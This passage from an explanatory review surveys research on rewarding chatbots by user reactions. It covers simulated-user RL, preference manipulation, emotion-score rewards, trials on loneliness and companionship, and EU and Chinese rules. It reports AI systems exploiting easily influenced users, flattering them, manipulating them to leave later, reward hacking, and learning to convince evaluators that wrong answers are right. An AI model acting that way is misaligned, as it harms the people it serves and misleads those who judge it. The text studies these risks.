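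Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the four settings with eleven models of up to 14 billion parameters. They made half the users easily influenced, so they did not retest the 2 per cent result. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others. Larger models exploited people less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

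Part of the explanation is the chatbot's role. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the models in the advice setting that they were therapists, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. Larger models seem better at following an explicit cue to be careful, but also at noticing from a user's writing style that they want approval. Safety training mattered too, since two medium-sized models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did.

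Their training method compared five replies to the same message, so it could reinforce only behaviour that a model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues had picked the best of 160 different conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data. The risk therefore depends on the training method as well as on the users.

Both teams used simulated feedback, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The stakes in that study were lower and the evaluators were not ordinary users, but they should be harder to mislead because a model can't adapt to each one. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a similar mixture of trusting users who reward agreement and sceptical users who don't, but its scores also come from a language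 model.

### Serving a wish or changing it

The simulated users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement. A chatbot that talks to someone for months could also change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant can earn reward by helping her, or by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food.

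With invented ratings, the choice over two weeks might look like this.

| What the assistant does | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with healthy meals in both weeks | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Soothes her worries, then orders fast food | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| The same, judged throughout by Alice as she was at the start | 4 | 1 | 5 |

An assistant trained on Alice's ratings as she gives them will choose to change her mind, because doing so scores 13 rather than 12. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because Alice is truly satisfied in the second week. She smiles sincerely, returns to the assistant, and would say in a survey that it had helped her. Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection, by contrast, was about a machine that produces false signs of happiness.

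*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes an earlier simulation in which a media recommender learned to make recommendations that changed simulated users' preferences. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much total reward each action will lead to. An ordinary algorithm can therefore find this strategy without anyone designing it to, though the simulated users' preferences had to be changeable.

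### Whose judgement should count?

To compare possible solutions, Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The total that counts each reaction as the person gives it is

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

where θ_t is the person's state of mind at step t, and H is the number of steps the system takes into account (its horizon). Replacing θ_t with θ_0 judges everything by what the person wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a fault in each.

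| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Even more freedom to influence, since earlier objections don't count |
| The person at the start | The system may stop people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still influence them |
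| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at the next step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the system can't plan |
| One version of the person that the designers consider right | Someone has to choose the version, and influence is still possible |
| Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

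Recommender systems that optimize for total clicks use the first objective. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the second, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, which gives a model an incentive to persuade or flatter them.

The third objective would protect Alice, but it would be bad for someone who starts out with harmful ideas. A therapy chatbot that kept to a patient's first wishes would keep supporting unhealthy thinking that the patient might otherwise have come to question. The objective can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

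The last objective accepts a plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version welcomes, such as teaching someone a skill they will always be glad to have, but rules out changing Alice's mind about food if the original Alice would object.

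Changing the horizon doesn't remove the problem either. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Leaving him alone earns 10 points a step. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points the first time and earns 100 each time after that. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so a system with a longer horizon will convert him. By contrast, only a short-sighted system would choose clickbait, which earns a click today but loses the user's trust. Cowen's plan to reward AI over days or months would therefore discourage some kinds of manipulation and encourage others.

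No formula based only on these numbers can settle which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but she will be glad of it once she is energetic. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. To treat the two cases differently, designers have to make a moral judgement that the reactions don't provide.

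### A simulated emotion score as reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used a similar method to Williams and colleagues and got a much more encouraging result. In *RLVER*, they trained a small version of Qwen to support people who were upset, using a simulated user's emotion as the reward. Each simulated user had a personality, a problem and a hidden goal for the conversation. After every reply, the simulator reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the whole conversation.

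The table shows the best version, which also learned to write out its thinking before each reply.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations that reached the top score | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Emotion score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics test | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming test | 26.7 | 28.0 |

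After training, the model's emotion score came close to the 82.4 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the leading model on this test, and its other abilities declined little. It praised and empathized much more than before. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice now tended to improve the user's mood instead of worsening it.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the two teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues report that their simulated users felt better, and by default the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the users in both training and testing. Williams and colleagues' simulated users also became more satisfied, and the researchers found the harm only because they looked for it separately. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge abilities such as insight and the quality of suggestions, which improved, but they did not test whether the chatbot had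 become more willing to support bad decisions.

The users in RLVER also wanted different things. Of the 500 training scenarios, 66 had a user who wanted critical analysis of what had gone wrong, and another 66 had one who wanted help with self-reflection. Flattering every user should therefore have earned a poor score. In Williams and colleagues' first therapy experiment, no user rewarded criticism, so nothing discouraged flattery.

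But RLVER also rewarded some of the behaviour that worried Cheng and colleagues. In 66 scenarios, the user wanted the chatbot to agree that they were not at fault, and in 57 they wanted praise. The reward depended on how the user felt, and nothing separately checked whether they were at fault. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because it follows from explicit steps of reasoning, but those steps show only how the simulated user would feel.

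The simulated users were also fairly easy to please. They reacted positively to 52 per cent of supportive replies, against 33 per cent for a stricter simulator the team built for comparison. When the chatbot was tested with the stricter simulator, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, which is still a good result. A chatbot trained on the stricter simulator scored only 44.7 on the same test, perhaps because it rarely got enough positive feedback to learn from.

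Later work has made emotional rewards more reliable in some respects. *Echo-N1* (2025) compares two reward models for empathetic conversation. Training against a version of WorldPM, which outputs a single score, led to severe reward hacking, while training against a generative reward model stayed stable. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulated users on logs of real conversations and had them rate each reply from the user's point of view. These ratings worked as well as rewards from a separate judge and cut the computing needed for reinforcement learning by more than half.

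*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward that changes during the conversation, because someone who first needs to be heard may later need advice. This method improved on RLVER in three tests, each scored by three language models. The paper also warns that such a reward can make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive, and advises developers to watch for manipulation and over-reliance. Researchers could test for manipulation directly by giving chatbots trained on emotion scores the same conversations that Williams and colleagues used, including the pharmacist's, and seeing what they advise.

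## Trials lasting weeks: whether people who enjoy an AI fare better

RLVER's simulated users felt better by the end of a conversation, but a simulation can't show whether people who talk to an AI neglect their friends or feel lonelier a month later. Several research teams have followed real people for weeks and measured their well-being separately from how much they liked the AI. These trials are directly relevant to Cowen's claim that an AI trained on people's reactions over time would improve their lives.

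### Turning a chatbot's friendliness up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. The chatbot was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. To change its manner, they used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals:

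$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

Here h is the activity in one of the model's middle layers, v is the vector and λ is the strength. The researchers trained v on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly (with jokes, claims of feelings or interest in the user) and the other reserved. Training adjusted v so that adding it made the friendly replies more probable and subtracting it made the reserved ones more probable. People got ordinary Llama at λ = 0, the friendliest version at +1 and the coldest at −1.

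An instruction such as "be warm" would have been simpler, but a user can persuade a model to drop an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point. But the vector also raised scores on sycophancy tests, from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. The friendlier versions in the trial were therefore probably more flattering too, and the results can't fully separate the effects of the two qualities.

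The main trial had 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Each person talked to one of five versions of the chatbot (λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned people at random to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the main trial and this group, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence.

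### What each measure would have rewarded

The table compares the two friendly versions with the two reserved ones. The differences are in points on a scale of 0 to 100, except for the difference in health, which is in standard deviations.

| Measure | Friendly minus reserved | What a reward based on it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 | Friendliness, strongly |
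| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 | Friendliness, weakly |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) | Neither |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Friendliness |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Friendliness |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 | Neither |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) | Neither |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for more companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, so a reward built on any of them would favour a moderately friendly AI over the friendliest one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 chatbots released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, below that peak, so these rewards would push it to become friendlier.

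People rated the friendly versions 0.17 points less engaging with each conversation, and the reserved versions 0.19 points more engaging. If both trends had continued linearly, the gap would have closed after about eleven more conversations. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations, as RLHF usually does, would therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot once they know it. Ratings from the fourth week would correct much of that error, which supports Cowen's preference for waiting.

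Delaying the reward doesn't help if it measures how much people want to come back. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendly ones. Over the same month, people felt less understood by the chatbot. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that friendliness led to one extra case of this for every 23 people. The classification is rough, because it uses only the direction of each person's trends, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of rewarding return visits, even if people decide to return after reflection, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

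The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behaviour. At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The rate was highest for the moderately friendly version, but people also often said goodbye to the coldest one, so friendly and reserved versions did not differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16 per cent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. A company that used long farewells as a reward would therefore be rewarding some that left people feeling worse.

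The health figures come from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being. The 95 per cent confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so friendliness is unlikely to have had a meaningful average effect in four weeks. Friendly versions lifted people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than reserved ones, but this advantage also shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (−0.06).

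Everyone in the main trial used an AI, so these comparisons can't show whether using one is good or bad for people. They show that a large difference in enjoyment and attachment can come with no difference in health. A reward based on enjoyment or attachment would have favored the version that scored higher on that measure, whether or not it was better for people.

### ChatGPT for 28 days

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of ChatGPT run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three forms (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional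 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as using it compulsively.

People who used the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who used text, so a reward for time spent would have favoured the expressive voice.

In March 2025, Fang and colleagues first reported that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time. Random assignment only partly protects that comparison from bias, because the voices changed how long people talked, so voice and text users who spent the same time may have differed in other ways. In a later version of the paper, they found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

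The much-quoted link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. People chose how far to go beyond five minutes, and averages ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Those who talked longer finished lonelier and more dependent, saw less of other people and reported more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point. That adjustment can't account for events during the month. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may both talk more to ChatGPT and end up lonelier. OpenAI also describes these links as correlations.

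The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time with other people, and the season or the holidays could explain either change. On this evidence, time spent with the chatbot is a poor reward because the heaviest users were doing worst, though the trial can't show that heavy use was the cause.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study whom people want to confide in. Over the 28 days, people's preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is a milder, real-world version of the problem Carroll and colleagues described with Alice, whose assistant changes what she wants and then gives it to her.

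Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger. A random draw then decided which one they chatted with by text for five minutes. People rated the AI clearly above the stranger only if they had asked for an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies to those people as no more empathetic than its replies to others, so the difference seems to have come from the people rather than the replies. Users of a companion app have all chosen an AI, so their approval may partly reflect that choice. After the chat, 70 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would pick an AI next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger.

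### Apps that object when users leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says they want to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and counted the replies that used guilt, pressure, curiosity or similar tactics to delay the exit.

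| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37 per cent. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

The audit can't show why the apps did this. A reward for continued conversation would encourage it, but so would instructions from the company or dramatic dialogue in the training data. Chai Research has publicly reported using such a reward, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five.

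De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people were free to leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
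|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Promises to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, and enjoyment did not explain why. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply made people more curious than a neutral farewell did, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. In three-quarters of the 250 prolonged conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed only to be polite.

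A system rewarded for the user's next message would learn all five tactics. Rewarding hearts had the opposite effect at Meta, where an assistant learned to say goodbye too often. A reward for retention would probably discourage the clinging replies, because people said those would make them quit. It might not discourage the most effective tactic, "one more thing", which put people off no more than a neutral farewell did. The ratings are weak evidence about retention, because they come from people who read a single exchange with an imaginary app. People might find the tactic more annoying if a chatbot used it every evening.

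### Giving up AI, or texting a stranger instead

Trials published in 2026 compared AI use with other ways of spending the time. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the ban. Work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use for 84 per cent of participants.

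| Change relative to the one-day group | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the study | −0.16 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Emotional state and broader well-being | No significant change |

Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Had they asked ChatGPT, they might have given each answer a thumbs-up, but their reactions to the answers would not have shown that ChatGPT had replaced a conversation with a colleague.

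The effect on loneliness is small, and several features of the trial make it less certain. People knew which group they were in. In the fourteen-day group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, against 74 per cent in the one-day group. The researchers also departed from their preregistered statistical model, though they disclosed this and got similar results with a method close to the original that also allowed for the dropouts. The time people had spent on AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell. This is another reason not to read the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial as a simple effect of the amount of use. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more.

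In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may make people feel better about the conversation but leave them lonelier.

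Other trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several institutions of Flourish, the app that let users leave without pressing them to stay. Users' emotional well-being improved, mainly because they had more positive feelings. Their sense of belonging and closeness to their university also rose, while the control group's stayed about the same. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, however little they used it, so the benefit can't come from counting only the people who liked it.

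*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier paper by the goodbye study's three researchers and Stefano Puntoni, reported a more favourable result. People felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot, and on most days they felt less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. The evidence for relief after each session is therefore stronger than the evidence for any lasting improvement.

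These results conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can be better than having nothing in particular to do and still be worse than a person. A company's users might otherwise be doing nothing in particular or talking to someone. The chatbot's purpose probably matters too. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* rates the evidence for short-term benefits as stronger for structured therapy programs than for companions. Therapy programs are designed to achieve something besides enjoyment, such as fewer symptoms.

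There is little evidence over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users completed the second survey, and they had all chosen to use the app themselves, so the direction of cause is uncertain. The loss of 63 per cent of participants also shows a problem with rewarding a chatbot for users' well-being a year later, because a company would find it just as hard to get answers from people who have left.

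### Europe's rules on reading emotions

The European Union's AI Act restricts the use of some of these signals. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover inferring emotions from typed text. Its preamble lists satisfaction and amusement as emotions. Detecting a smile or a frown doesn't count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

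A tutor that learned from pupils' expressions, as Hume suggested, would probably be illegal in a European school if it inferred their emotions. An employer could reward a coding assistant when programmers keep its code, but not when their faces show satisfaction. The taxi game's mapping is a harder case because it converted facial movements into points without naming an emotion. A court might decide that guessing whether someone is pleased counts as inferring emotion, whatever the output is called.

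Elsewhere, companies may read emotions if they meet certain conditions. Since 2 August 2026, those who use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. The law firm VdA notes that that year's amendments did not change this date. They did delay the stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

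Article 5 also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, so it can cover a tactic that a model learned from its reward without any designer intending it. Keeping someone for another minute and a half with "one more thing" would hardly meet the high threshold for harm, and a regulator would struggle to trace months of growing dependence to particular replies.

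### China's rules on emotional dependence

A Chinese draft regulation of December 2025 addressed dependence more directly, targeting addiction and other psychological harm from AI companions and chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). It barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. The consent rule would have applied to logs like the ones Chai used.

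The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate human personality in sustained emotional interaction (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Article 10 regulates design (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*), and Article 16 sets out data duties, according to a parallel Digital Policy Alert entry.

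A company can formally comply with a ban on addiction as a design goal and still reward its chatbot for getting users to send more messages, because no one there has to intend to make users dependent. An inspector would therefore have to examine the reward as well as the stated purpose. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) makes a related criticism, that current regulation is badly suited to people who start with practical questions and come to rely on a general chatbot for comfort. Among other measures, it proposes warning people when they first sign up that using the AI may weaken their preference for human company.
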